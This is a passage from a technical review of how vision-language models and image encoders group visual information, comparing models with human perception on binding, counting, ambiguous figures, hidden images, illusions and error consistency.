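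Models' errors on photographs fit this account. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on rows of three to six similar objects, with questions such as what colour the leftmost car is. When a model gave another object's colour or position, that object was next to the right one about 80 percent of the time. Picking one of the other objects at random would give a neighbour about 60 percent of the time, because most rows had only three objects. Slightly imprecise locations would produce this excess, but neighbouring objects could also interfere with each other inside the encoder.

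### Pointing at objects one by one

A model can also write an object's location into its answer. The Molmo models learn to point to objects by giving their coordinates as text. When Molmo-7B counts, it lists each object's coordinates and then gives the total. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its internal attention moved from object to object as it wrote each object's coordinates, although the training never specified where attention should go.

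Attention matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19. To test whether attention determined the coordinates, Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention map for one object with the map for another. The swap also had by far the largest effect in layer 19, because of a few heads that they call search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, where disabling even a few of them reduced accuracy substantially, while disabling random heads did not.

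The replacements also gave some evidence of how Molmo moves from one object to the next. When the researchers gave it the attention map of an object later in its usual order, it continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they gave it the map of an object it had already counted, it still continued with the next uncounted one. The model therefore seems to keep track of how far it has got.

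The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL in two ways to find out whether pointing improves accuracy. One version learned to give the answer directly, and the other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. Before this training, the model did very badly when told to count by pointing.

For visual search, both versions trained on 2,000 pictures, each with 50 objects and at most one target. Both became nearly perfect on pictures with a single target, even though the test used new combinations of colour and letter. With more targets, up to 50, only the pointing version stayed accurate. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut that depended on having only one target.

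For counting, training pictures had up to 10 objects and test pictures had 11 to 15. The pointing version still counted well on the test pictures, while the direct version's accuracy fell to zero. This comparison is less informative, because the direct version never saw a correct answer above 10 during this training. The pointing version numbers each object, so it can get the total from the last number in its list. On photographs, the pointing version again did better with larger numbers, but both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on.

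The training worked less well when dots replaced the coordinates but the descriptions stayed, and when the coordinates came after the description. It worked best when the location came immediately before the features, the same order in which Qwen2-VL's layers compute them. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but they measured counting and search accuracy, not how often a model assigned one object's colour to another.

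### Whether the encoder or the language model is at fault

A wrong answer can mean that the encoder never represented the necessary information or that the language model didn't use it. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the two directly. They connected four frozen encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, and gave each complete model six visual tasks. They also solved the tasks from the encoder's output alone, usually by choosing the option whose embedding was most similar to that of a reference. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the encoders:

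| Task | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 with Vicuna | SigLIP alone | SigLIP with Vicuna | SigLIP with Vicuna, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 39.1 | 30.4 | 31.5 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 63.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Choose the nearer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 84.0 | 66.3 | 61.2 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 24.8 | 14.7 | 16.0 |
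| Match art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| Find the different 3D object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 58.7 | 32.0 | 30.7 |

The complete models did much worse than the encoders alone, and on most tasks the one using SigLIP scored about the same with a blank image as with the real one. The same similarity method generally still worked on the language model's layers, which shows that the information was still present there. On all but a few tasks, training the language model on 5,000 examples improved accuracy more than training the encoder or the connector with the same number of adjustable weights.

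Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck, but their comparison gives the complete model a harder task than the similarity method. In the matching tasks, the researchers tell the similarity method which patches to compare, while the complete model has to find dots labelled A to D, compare the points underneath and answer with a letter. Training the language model may partly teach it to read these labels. SigLIP alone was also at chance (25 percent) when matching parts by function, so the language model can't be the only cause of that failure.

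*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) shows how much the choice of readout matters. Qwen3-VL-8B found the exact copy of a squiggle 41 percent of the time. Comparing the visual features directly gave 100 percent, but that is almost guaranteed when the two shapes have identical pixels. A probe that the paper considers fairer reached 64 percent, which reduces the gap with the model's answers from 59 points to 23. The answer format can also hide what a model can do. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, found that Gemini lost 11.1 points on photographs when the answer options were coordinates.

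*Sophon* provides stronger evidence that the language model is at fault. It tests models with two overlaid sets of dots, asking, for example, which way the red set should move to line up with the blue one. Open models answered correctly only 35 to 55 percent of the time, although probes on encoders like theirs reached about 85 percent. Probes also recovered left and right with 80 to 86 percent accuracy from the language model's final layer, at the position where it produces its answer, so the information was present there even though the model often answered wrongly.

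The researchers then trained different parts of the language model on 1,000 examples. Training only the early and middle layers gave 96 to 102 percent of the improvement from training the whole language model, while training only the late layers gave at most 17 percent. The encoders' probe scores barely changed. The failure therefore seems to be in how the middle layers prepare the information for the later ones. But training on ordinary grids didn't help with questions about polar grids. Rotation was difficult for the encoders too, with probe scores of 57 to 78 percent, compared with 97 to 100 percent for shifts and changes of size. Not every vision-language model has this gap, since Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77 to 83 percent on the benchmark.

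Assouel and colleagues showed that language models use location codes, but not where these codes come from. Cui and colleagues studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families and found that most of the location information comes from the encoder. The language model adds its own location information, which matters mainly when the encoder's is weak or missing.

Linear probes on the visual tokens, taken before the language model's first layer, identified whether an object was first, second or third with nearly perfect accuracy. The same probes gave consistent predictions on the background around each object. This complicates Assouel and colleagues' claim that the codes are stored in each object's own patches, although both could be true if models can read a location from either the object's patches or the background around it. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information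 Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that a few background tokens contribute to answers about objects.

Cui and colleagues strengthened the encoder's location signal across all the visual tokens, which corrected up to 55 percent of the spatial questions that models had got wrong on COCO photographs. That figure doesn't account for correct answers that the change may have made wrong. The result suggests that information can be present in the encoder's output but too weak for the language model to use reliably, in which case improving either the encoder or the language model might help. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language model could largely make up for a loss of context in CLIP's visual features, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the encoder supplied the needed information.

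For small open models and simple pictures, the evidence points mainly to the language model. The evidence is much weaker for crowded pictures, where binding errors are most common, because most of these comparisons used pictures with a few objects or marked points.

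## Ambiguous figures, camouflage and illusions

In an ordinary photograph, colour, texture, outline and familiarity usually suggest the same grouping. A model can describe a red car correctly using any of them, so a correct answer is weak evidence about how it grouped the patches. Pictures in which these cues conflict or disappear are more informative. Rubin's vase can be seen as a white vase on a black background or as two black faces on a white background, although the pixels stay the same. A camouflaged object matches its surroundings in colour and texture, so only its overall form distinguishes it. In an illusion, two equal things look different.

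The best-known pictures of this kind are flawed tests because models train on books and websites that explain them. A model might use that text to name both readings of Rubin's vase without grouping the picture's regions in either way.

### Reversible figures

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models, including CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, on 29 reversible figures. The study gave each model both interpretations as text and measured which one it rated as more probable. Most models clearly preferred one reading. Changing the brightness or tint made little difference except in CLIP and one version of BLIP-2, and most models kept similar preferences even when the image became monochrome. Much of the preference must therefore have come from the words. In one figure, replacing "beggar" with the rarer word "panhandler" strongly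 shifted the preference towards the other reading, a face. Rotating the figures had more effect than changing their colours.

The researchers also tested the models on eight versions of Rubin's vase that 70 people had judged in an earlier study. People favoured the vase when the faces formed a continuous background, but the models did not. Both people and the models favoured the faces when something broke up the uniformity of the profiles, but the models also favoured them when the profiles were uniform.

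Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, found more human-like behaviour in five LLaVA models. They tested the models on a classic duck-rabbit and on 50 new figures, made with an image generator, that the models could not have memorised. Turning the classic figure slightly changed the favoured answer from duck to rabbit. The favoured answer also reversed at some angle for 37 to 44 of the new figures, depending on the model. Adding a red circle made "duck" more likely when it was near the duck's beak and "rabbit" more likely when it was near the rabbit's mouth. These positions roughly match where people look when they see each animal.

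The wording of the question also affected the answer. Adding "It's Easter" made "rabbit" more likely. Such hints had almost no effect when the picture showed only the other animal, so they influenced the choice between readings the image already supported.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, translating each visual token into the word it most resembled gave "bird" at some patches and "rabbit" at others. Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between these patches, and erasing one animal's patches almost removed its name from the answer. The wording of the hints, by contrast, acted mostly on the language side, since changes in which patches the text attended to accounted for only about 3 percent of the hints' effect.

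The models rarely reported both readings, even when asked for every animal in the image. For the new figures, at the angle where the two readings were balanced, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned about 10 percent probability to answers that named several animals, compared with at least 98 percent for a duck and a rabbit side by side. It also counted one object in the ambiguous figures and two in the side-by-side pictures. The researchers copied individual visual tokens from a side-by-side picture into an ambiguous one, and a few of these tokens raised both the count and the tendency to name a second animal. Some models reported both readings more often after a hint that the picture contained two animals, so giving a single answer is a default that a hint can change.

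In the duck-rabbit figure, both animals occupy the same region, so choosing between them doesn't require regrouping any patches. A figure that can be seen as either a raven or a bear is a better test of grouping, because the animals occupy different regions and the border between them belongs to whichever animal is seen. On the raven-bear figure, three of the five models gave 43 to 51 percent of the probability to answers that named both animals, and these three also gave a lower probability to the picture containing only one object.

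People who keep looking at a reversible figure see it switch back and forth. These models encode the image once, so the experiments have no equivalent of this switching. Neither study tested a model released after 2024.

### Words and animals hidden in scenes

Image generators can hide a word in a realistic scene by arranging roofs, trees and shadows so that their light and dark areas form the letters. People can often read the word by squinting or stepping back. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) hid words and objects in 112 scenes and tested 11 models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In June 2025, the models found between 0 and 5.36 percent of the hidden items. Asking directly whether the right answer was in the picture barely helped, and adjusting brightness and contrast almost never worked. Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy to between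 91 and 100 percent.

Patch size may partly explain why shrinking an image helps models read hidden text. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a hidden letter 280 pixels tall spans 20 patches of 14 pixels each, and each patch shows leaves or part of a roof. At a tenth of that size, the letter spans only two patches and the leaves have blurred together. But having fewer patches can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking also helps LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to 336 × 336 pixels. For that model, shrinking blurs the image without changing the number of patches it fills, yet accuracy on hidden text rose from 0 to 91 percent.

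Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, separated the two effects. They hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in noise patterns and realistic scenes, then gave each model the original image with three copies that they had both blurred and shrunk by different amounts. On the largest characters, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 77.2 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for blurring alone and 31.8 percent for shrinking alone. The table gives results from March 2026, in percent:

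| Viewer | Plain characters | Hidden in noise | Hidden in scenes | Noise, with copies | Scenes, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 62.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 25.8 | 5.2 | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 58.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 97.7 | 20.0 | 4.4 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| People | Not tested | 99.5 | 99.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

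The ten people in the study could squint and move back, while the models received one fixed image. The models' scores with the copies are therefore a fairer comparison, and they are much closer to the human scores. Character size also affected accuracy, as the patch explanation predicts. Without the copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4 percent of small characters hidden in noise but only 1.7 percent of large ones.

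A later test found much smaller gains from shrinking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, made 6,000 images with the hidden pattern at three strengths and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shrinking each image to 40 pixels wide raised the model's accuracy from 6.3 to 19.4 percent on outlines of animals and objects, and from 2.6 to 53.6 percent on words. At the weakest strength, it recognised only 2.8 percent of the outlines and 9.1 percent of the words. Rearranging the letters of real words into anagrams lowered accuracy by 34.8 points, so some of the success with words came from guessing. Shrinking also produced false alarms. When the question said that the image contained a hidden animal or object but allowed the answer "none", the model named something in 10.5 percent of ordinary photographs.

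Liu and colleagues then trained a small separate network to recover the hidden pattern from the full image. Given the recovered pattern, the same model recognised 60.2 percent of the outlines. It could therefore recognise many of these shapes once the other network had separated them from the scene.

The encoder seems to be the weak point here, unlike in Fu and colleagues' matching tasks. In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read text hidden in scenes. Training only the encoder raised accuracy from 0 to 86.7 percent, while training only the language model left it at 0. The improvement did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style, so the encoder probably learned this type of image rather than a general way to find hidden forms. Shrinking these images raised accuracy, but shrinking and then enlarging them lowered it, which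 is hard to reconcile with LLaVA's improvement.

### Sparse shapes and newer models

Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GestaltBench*, tested newer models in November 2026 and compared them with seven people who each saw a sample of the images. Scores are in percent:

| Task | People | Best of 11 models | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words hidden in scenes | 82.9 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
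| Phrases hidden in scenes | 88.6 | 17.5 | 0.9 | 14.0 |
| Animals hidden in scenes | 80.0 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Figures made of coloured dots | 65.7 | 46.6 | 26.7 | 39.3 |
| Animals in sparse black and white | 71.4 | 88.2 | 72.9 | 82.4 |

The last row makes it unlikely that the models' main problem is joining scattered pieces. They did well when shown only fragments of an animal's contours, but failed when the patches that made up the hidden shape also formed a complete, sensible scene.

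The main test asked models to describe the image, with a hint about the type of target, while people answered direct questions. This difference doesn't explain why the models scored lower than people. On a 60-item version with the same questions for both, GPT-5.5 scored 18.3 percent and Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for two people. Newer models were not consistently better. Across all 12 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6 percent and the older GPT-5.1 averaged 22.3 percent.

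Tests with coloured dots, based on the Ishihara plates that doctors use to check colour vision, camouflage a figure without a competing scene. In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) found large gaps between human and model performance on such images, especially when the colours were similar. Training models to match each camouflaged figure with its plain silhouette helped them recover the overall shape. Higher resolution alone does not solve the problem, since *HueManity* (2025) reports that Qwen VL Max failed on its dot patterns at every size from 300 to 1,300 pixels. *Align and Surpass Human Camouflaged Perception* (2025) found that training a model to shift its focus step by step before answering improved its detection of camouflaged objects.

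None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the tests of hidden words did not let models edit the images. Shrinking an image takes one line of code, so a model with image tools might do much better. It would also have to pick the version that gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues tried the method from Chen and Soydaner's *Now You See the Hate* (2026), which asks a model about seven altered versions of each image. At least one answer was right for 45.1 percent of the hidden outlines, but the most common answer was right for only 19.4 percent.

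### Illusions and their altered copies

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. Shapes that cause an illusion, like these fins, are called inducers. A model that recognises the figure can answer that the lines are equal without comparing them. To detect this, researchers make one line longer and check whether the model still answers "equal".

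Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested models on pictures that resemble illusions but aren't, such as circles that look different in size because they really are. Many models called them illusions. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, compared genuine and fake illusions and suggested that models may answer from prior knowledge.

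An altered copy isn't enough by itself, because a model may simply be bad at noticing small differences. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, therefore also removed the inducers from both the original and the altered pictures. They tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions and counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly. The table gives some of the scores from January 2026, in percent:

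| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | No inducers, original | No inducers, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

On the illusions, the first four models all average about 48 percent, so an average would hide the difference between them. Sun and colleagues compare the change in accuracy with and without inducers:

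$$R = \frac{|\text{original} - \text{altered}|_{\text{with inducers}}}{|\text{original} - \text{altered}|_{\text{without inducers}}}$$

For GPT-5, $R$ is 87.3/44.3, or 1.97. Altering the picture hurt the model's performance about twice as much when the famous pattern was present, which Sun and colleagues attribute to memory overriding vision. $R$ is about 1 for Claude Opus 4.1. It is 0.13 for the small Qwen model because that model missed most of the real differences even without inducers.

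A model could also get a high $R$ by perceiving the illusion rather than by relying on memory. If inducers make a disc look smaller and the researchers enlarge it slightly, the two effects could cancel out, and the model would answer "equal". GPT-5's results are evidence against this explanation, because it scored no more than about 5 percent at every size of change, including changes that people reliably noticed. But the scale of changes is hard to interpret, because GPT-5's accuracy without inducers fell as the changes grew, even though larger differences should be easier to see.

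Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered versions of size illusions by 64 points but lowered its score on the originals by 84. The model may have just switched from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different".

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 with new drawings of 25 illusions, each also drawn with the inducers reversed and with them removed. Without inducers, Sonnet detected real differences of 10 percent at least 99 percent of the time, much better than the older models did on Sun and colleagues' pictures. When asked which line or disc was actually larger, it almost never gave the illusory answer. But the two were equal in every picture with inducers, so Sonnet could also have answered correctly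 by recalling the famous figure. Watanabe did not test inducers combined with a real difference, the condition in which GPT-5 failed.

When Watanabe asked how the picture looked, the illusory answers returned. Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side, so a model that always prefers one side would pick the illusory side half the time. With reasoning on, Sonnet picked the illusory side in 85 percent of the answers that named a side, even after Watanabe had told it that the two were equal. A simple preference for one side can't explain this, but a remembered rule such as "the line with outward fins looks longer" could, because it also works on the reversed copy. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe these figures.

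The copies without the illusion revealed clear cases of recall. When the discs of a Kanizsa triangle faced outwards, so that people would see no triangle, the models still reported one 90 to 100 percent of the time. Reporting a Kanizsa triangle is therefore poor evidence that these models complete its edges, regardless of whether masked autoencoders do. Sonnet with reasoning was 99 percent accurate at naming the direction in which a still image appears to people to rotate, but it also reported rotation in the copy that looks still to them.

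Models are less likely to answer from memory when an illusion is obscure. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes one that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-32B never named in 80 attempts, whereas Claude and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions every time. According to the title, models still showed the human bias. This is better evidence that the models were responding to the image than the same result on a classic illusion would be, although a model can learn about an illusion without learning its name.

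A model with image tools could answer many of these questions by measurement. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave a model tools to draw lines, crop regions and place them side by side. Its performance held up on unfamiliar versions of the illusions, but it remained biased towards reporting an illusory effect as real. It could locate things to the pixel and still reach the wrong conclusion from lines it had added itself.

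## How closely the grouping matches human perception

In most photographs, good encoders locate objects where people do, so it is more informative to compare which groupings are difficult for each. People take longer to group some parts of a scene than others, and they misidentify some shapes more often. Researchers have tested whether encoders' patch embeddings can predict these differences, and whether models and people make mistakes on the same images.

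### Two dots on a photograph

Adeli and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether the dots lay on the same object or on different ones. In every photograph, one object covered the centre and a second overlapped it. One dot was always in the centre, where participants had to keep looking, and the other was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away. (A thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide.)

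Each of the 255 photographs came in four versions, for a total of 1,020 trials. The second dot was either near the first or far from it, and either on the same object or on the other one. The researchers matched the distances between the dots across same-object and different-object versions, so participants could not infer the answer from distance. Each participant saw only one version of a photograph, and about 18 people answered each trial.

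Participants were right 90 percent of the time, with little difference between the versions, but they answered faster when both dots were on the same object. On those trials, they took longer when the dots were farther apart, while distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. This fits the idea that attention starts at the central dot and spreads through the object, reaching nearer dots sooner.

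People also answered more slowly when an edge within the object separated the dots, when the dots lay on parts with different textures, and when they were on a narrow part or close to the border. They were slower too when the scene contained several objects of the same category, such as two red cars.

### Predicting how long people take

To test the encoders, Adeli and colleagues joined the last-layer embeddings of the patches under the two dots into one list of numbers. They trained a small neural network to answer "same" or "different" from these lists, using about 30,000 similar trials on other photographs. They then trained a network of the same kind to predict the average human reaction time on each trial. They trained it on 90 percent of the human trials, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every trial.

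Reaction times are noisy, so even a perfect theory of grouping could not predict them exactly. To estimate the noise, the researchers split the participants into two random halves and correlated the halves' average times across trials. Over 20 splits, the rank correlation averaged 0.42, which they call the noise ceiling. They divided each encoder's correlation with the human times by this number. For DINOv3, that gives

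$$\text{normalised fit} = \frac{r_{\text{model, people}}}{r_{\text{people, people}}} = \frac{0.348}{0.42} \approx 0.83$$

The nine encoders, all of base size, scored as follows:

| Encoder | Training | Same or different (%) | Normalised fit to reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3, convolutional | Imitation of a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7 | 0.76 |
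| MAE | Masked image modelling | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO | Self-distillation | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| Transformer, larger ImageNet | Class labels | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Transformer, standard ImageNet | Class labels | 70.6 | 0.59 |
| Convolutional, larger ImageNet | Class labels | 67.4 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, standard ImageNet | Class labels | 60.0 | 0.47 |

DINOv3's 91.9 percent doesn't show that it groups better than people. Its readout was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the participants had to answer quickly about a dot in their peripheral vision.

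The normalised fit also overstates how closely the encoders match people. An encoder scores 1 if it predicts one half of the participants as well as the other half does, but the data from both halves are noisy. A model that predicted the true average time for every trial would correlate with each half at roughly $\sqrt{0.42}$, or 0.65. DINOv3's correlation of 0.348 is about 54 percent of that.

The times predicted from DINOv3 reproduced both the faster answers for the same object and the effect of distance within it. This is weak evidence on its own, because the readout was trained on human times that contain both patterns. The correlations between predicted and human times within each of the four versions are more informative. They were 0.32 to 0.43 for DINOv3, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 for the weakest encoder, so the embeddings also carry information about which photographs are difficult.

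### Changing a supervised encoder's patch similarities

Adeli and colleagues suspected that encoders matched people better when their patch similarities followed object boundaries more closely. For each trial, they computed the central patch's affinity map and measured how well it separated the rest of the object containing that patch from everything else. Encoders that did better on this measure also predicted human reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine encoders. The correlation was 0.92 when a linear readout replaced the neural network.

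Nine encoders are a small sample, and several are closely related. An encoder with generally better patch embeddings might do well on both measures, even if object-centred similarity had no special role.

An experiment with four supervised networks provides better evidence. The researchers retrained the last block of each network to classify ImageNet photographs, with an added penalty for differences between its Gram matrix and DINOv3's. DINOv3's training uses a similar penalty, Gram anchoring, to preserve patch similarities. After retraining with the penalty, accuracy on the two-dot task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the network. The normalised fit rose from 0.59 in both transformers to 0.72 in one and 0.70 in the other, and rose less in the convolutional networks. ImageNet accuracy was the same whether the networks were retrained with or without the penalty, so better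 recognition doesn't explain the gains.

As a control, Adeli and colleagues trained the two transformers to match DINOv3's [CLS] token instead. This did not improve the models' fit to people (0.59 to 0.59, and 0.59 to 0.58). They conclude that the improvement comes from matching the similarities between patches. But the Gram penalty also provides information about every patch, while the [CLS] penalty provides only one vector per image. A better control would be to train the transformers to match DINOv3's patch embeddings directly. If that improved the fit as much, the benefit might come from any detailed training on patches.

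Retraining only one block produced these gains, so the earlier layers of the supervised networks probably already contained much of the information needed to separate the objects, even though the original last layer made it hard to extract.

### Why MAE and supervised encoders change places

MAE scored 80.7 percent on the two-dot task, higher than the two supervised transformers, which scored 70.6 and 72.2 percent. In the final version of Li and colleagues' study, the supervised encoder did better, scoring 84.2 percent to MAE's 76.3 percent.

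The choice of layer may account for the supervised encoders' lower scores. Li and colleagues reported each encoder's best layer, which for the supervised encoder was 39 percent of the way through the network. Adeli and colleagues used the last layer, whose output in a supervised encoder is used to classify the main object. That task may require little information about which patches belong to which instance. *Teaching Matters* found that attention differs clearly between training methods from the middle layers onward. In the second half of the network, DINO's average [CLS] attention formed blobs centred on objects, while attention in CLIP and the supervised encoder formed sparse repeating patterns.

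The choice of layer can't explain why MAE scored higher on the two-dot task than in Li and colleagues' test. MAE's last layer beat guessing by about 31 points on the two-dot task. In Li and colleagues' test, even its best layer, which was near the start of the network, beat a constant answer of "different" by only 3.7 points.

The readout could explain part of this difference. Adeli and colleagues' neural network can combine two embeddings more flexibly than Li and colleagues' quadratic probe, so it might recover grouping information from MAE that the probe misses. However, Tartaglini and Lepori's quadratic probe separated identical blobs with 99 percent accuracy using MAE, so such a probe can work well on MAE in simple scenes.

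The two studies also used different image pairs. Class is a strong cue in Li and colleagues' random pairs, while Adeli and colleagues used overlapping objects and matched distances, which may favour an encoder that represents local boundaries well. Li and colleagues tested large networks, while Adeli and colleagues tested base-size ones, and the supervised encoders may have been trained differently.

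No one has tested this explanation. A direct test would apply both readouts to every layer of the same networks, using both sets of images. If the supervised encoder's best layer outperformed MAE on the two-dot task, the choice of layer would explain much of the conflict. The results so far show that supervised encoders' last layers match human grouping poorly, but their middle layers might do better.

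### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

An encoder can be as accurate as people but fail on different images than they do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with people on four tasks, using data from earlier human studies. The models were 15 encoders, 7 open vision-language models and 23 closed ones, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

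In one task, models had to recognise 80 solid black silhouettes of things such as bears, bottles and trucks, choosing from 16 options. Ten people had previously identified the same silhouettes, with an average accuracy of 71.9 percent. Athreya and Malladi scored how well each model's errors matched theirs with a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020) called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

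Here $A$ is the observed agreement, which is how often the model and a randomly chosen person are both right or both wrong. If 90 percent of people recognise an image, the agreement on that image is 0.9 when the model is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, and $A$ is the average over all images. $E$ is the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated. With $M$ as the model's accuracy and $P$ as the people's average accuracy, it is

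$$E = MP + (1-M)(1-P)$$

In a hypothetical test, four silhouettes are recognised by 100, 90, 90 and 20 percent of people, an average of 75 percent. Two models also score 75 percent, but the first misses the hardest silhouette and the second misses the easiest. For both models, the agreement with people expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The first model's observed agreement is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9, which gives $\kappa$ = 0.73. The second model's is (0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5, which gives $\kappa$ = −0.33. A model whose errors were unrelated to people's would score 0.

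On the real silhouettes, the average $\kappa$ between pairs of people was 0.489. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people on average, but only four of these matched or exceeded that level of consistency. They are the first four models in this table of selected results:

| Viewer | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
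| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.0 | 0.452 |
| DINOv2 | 80.0 | 0.441 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5 | 0.319 |
| Supervised transformer | 76.2 | 0.218 |
| MAE | 38.8 | 0.188 |

CLIP came close to the human level, while the more accurate SigLIP did not. Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of only 0.38.

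With 80 images, though, the exact ranking is uncertain. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials per model and found that many earlier comparisons of this kind were not statistically reliable. Agreement between people also varies widely around the 0.489 average. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, $\kappa$ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. SigLIP and Claude Sonnet 5 are both within this range, so their errors are no more unusual than those of some people.

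The silhouettes are also a weak test of grouping. Athreya and Malladi use them to measure closure, but a solid silhouette already has a complete outline and stands out clearly from its background, so the difficulty is recognising the shape. MAE's low score may therefore reflect how poorly its features separate object classes, which would explain why it did much better on the two-dot task.

### Similarity tasks and open vision-language models

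In two of the other tasks, models had to find the odd one out among three coloured marks or three photographed objects. For the photographs, CLIP chose the same object as people in 49.8 percent of 500 trials, the best result of any encoder. None of the seven open vision-language models exceeded 39 percent, which a model would score by always choosing the most common position. For the colours, DINOv2 was the best encoder at 70 percent, and the best open vision-language model scored 45 percent.

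Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the organisation in these models' encoders reaches their answers. But their comparison gave the encoders an easier task. The encoders received each item as a separate image, and the researchers picked the odd one out by comparing the embeddings. The vision-language models received all three items in one numbered image and had to reply with a number, and several small models gave nearly the same number every time. Ten closed models beat CLIP on the photographs in this format, so the format doesn't make the task impossible, but it may still hinder smaller models.

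The silhouette results also show that human-like behaviour can persist in the complete model. LLaVA-1.5's errors matched people's about as well as CLIP's did, although LLaVA-1.5 uses a larger CLIP encoder than the one tested here.

The fourth task was to count the colours in a scatterplot. Earlier research suggests that people have trouble with more than about 6 to 12 colours, but no family of models showed a corresponding drop in performance. The test used only 40 plots and had no record of individual human answers, so it can't show much about whether models and people find the same plots difficult.

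Model rankings varied between tasks, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. The two odd-one-out tasks measure how similar separate items seem, so they don't show which patches of one image a model would group together.

### What similar behaviour shows about mechanism

Matching human errors is not strong evidence that a model works like a person. Error consistency records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If people mistake a bear for a dog and a model calls it an oven, the measure counts this as agreement. Athreya and Malladi therefore also measured how often models gave the most common human answer. GPT-5.5 gave that answer on 80 percent of the silhouettes, more often than it gave the correct one, so it reproduced some specific human mistakes.

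Even identical mistakes can have different causes. People and models could both fail to recognize a bear's silhouette from an unusual angle because it lacks information any viewer would need, even if they process the image differently. In the two-dot study, the readout could use anything in the embeddings that correlates with human speed, including texture and how close a dot is to the border. Its success shows that the embeddings contain such information, but not that the encoder groups patches the way people do.

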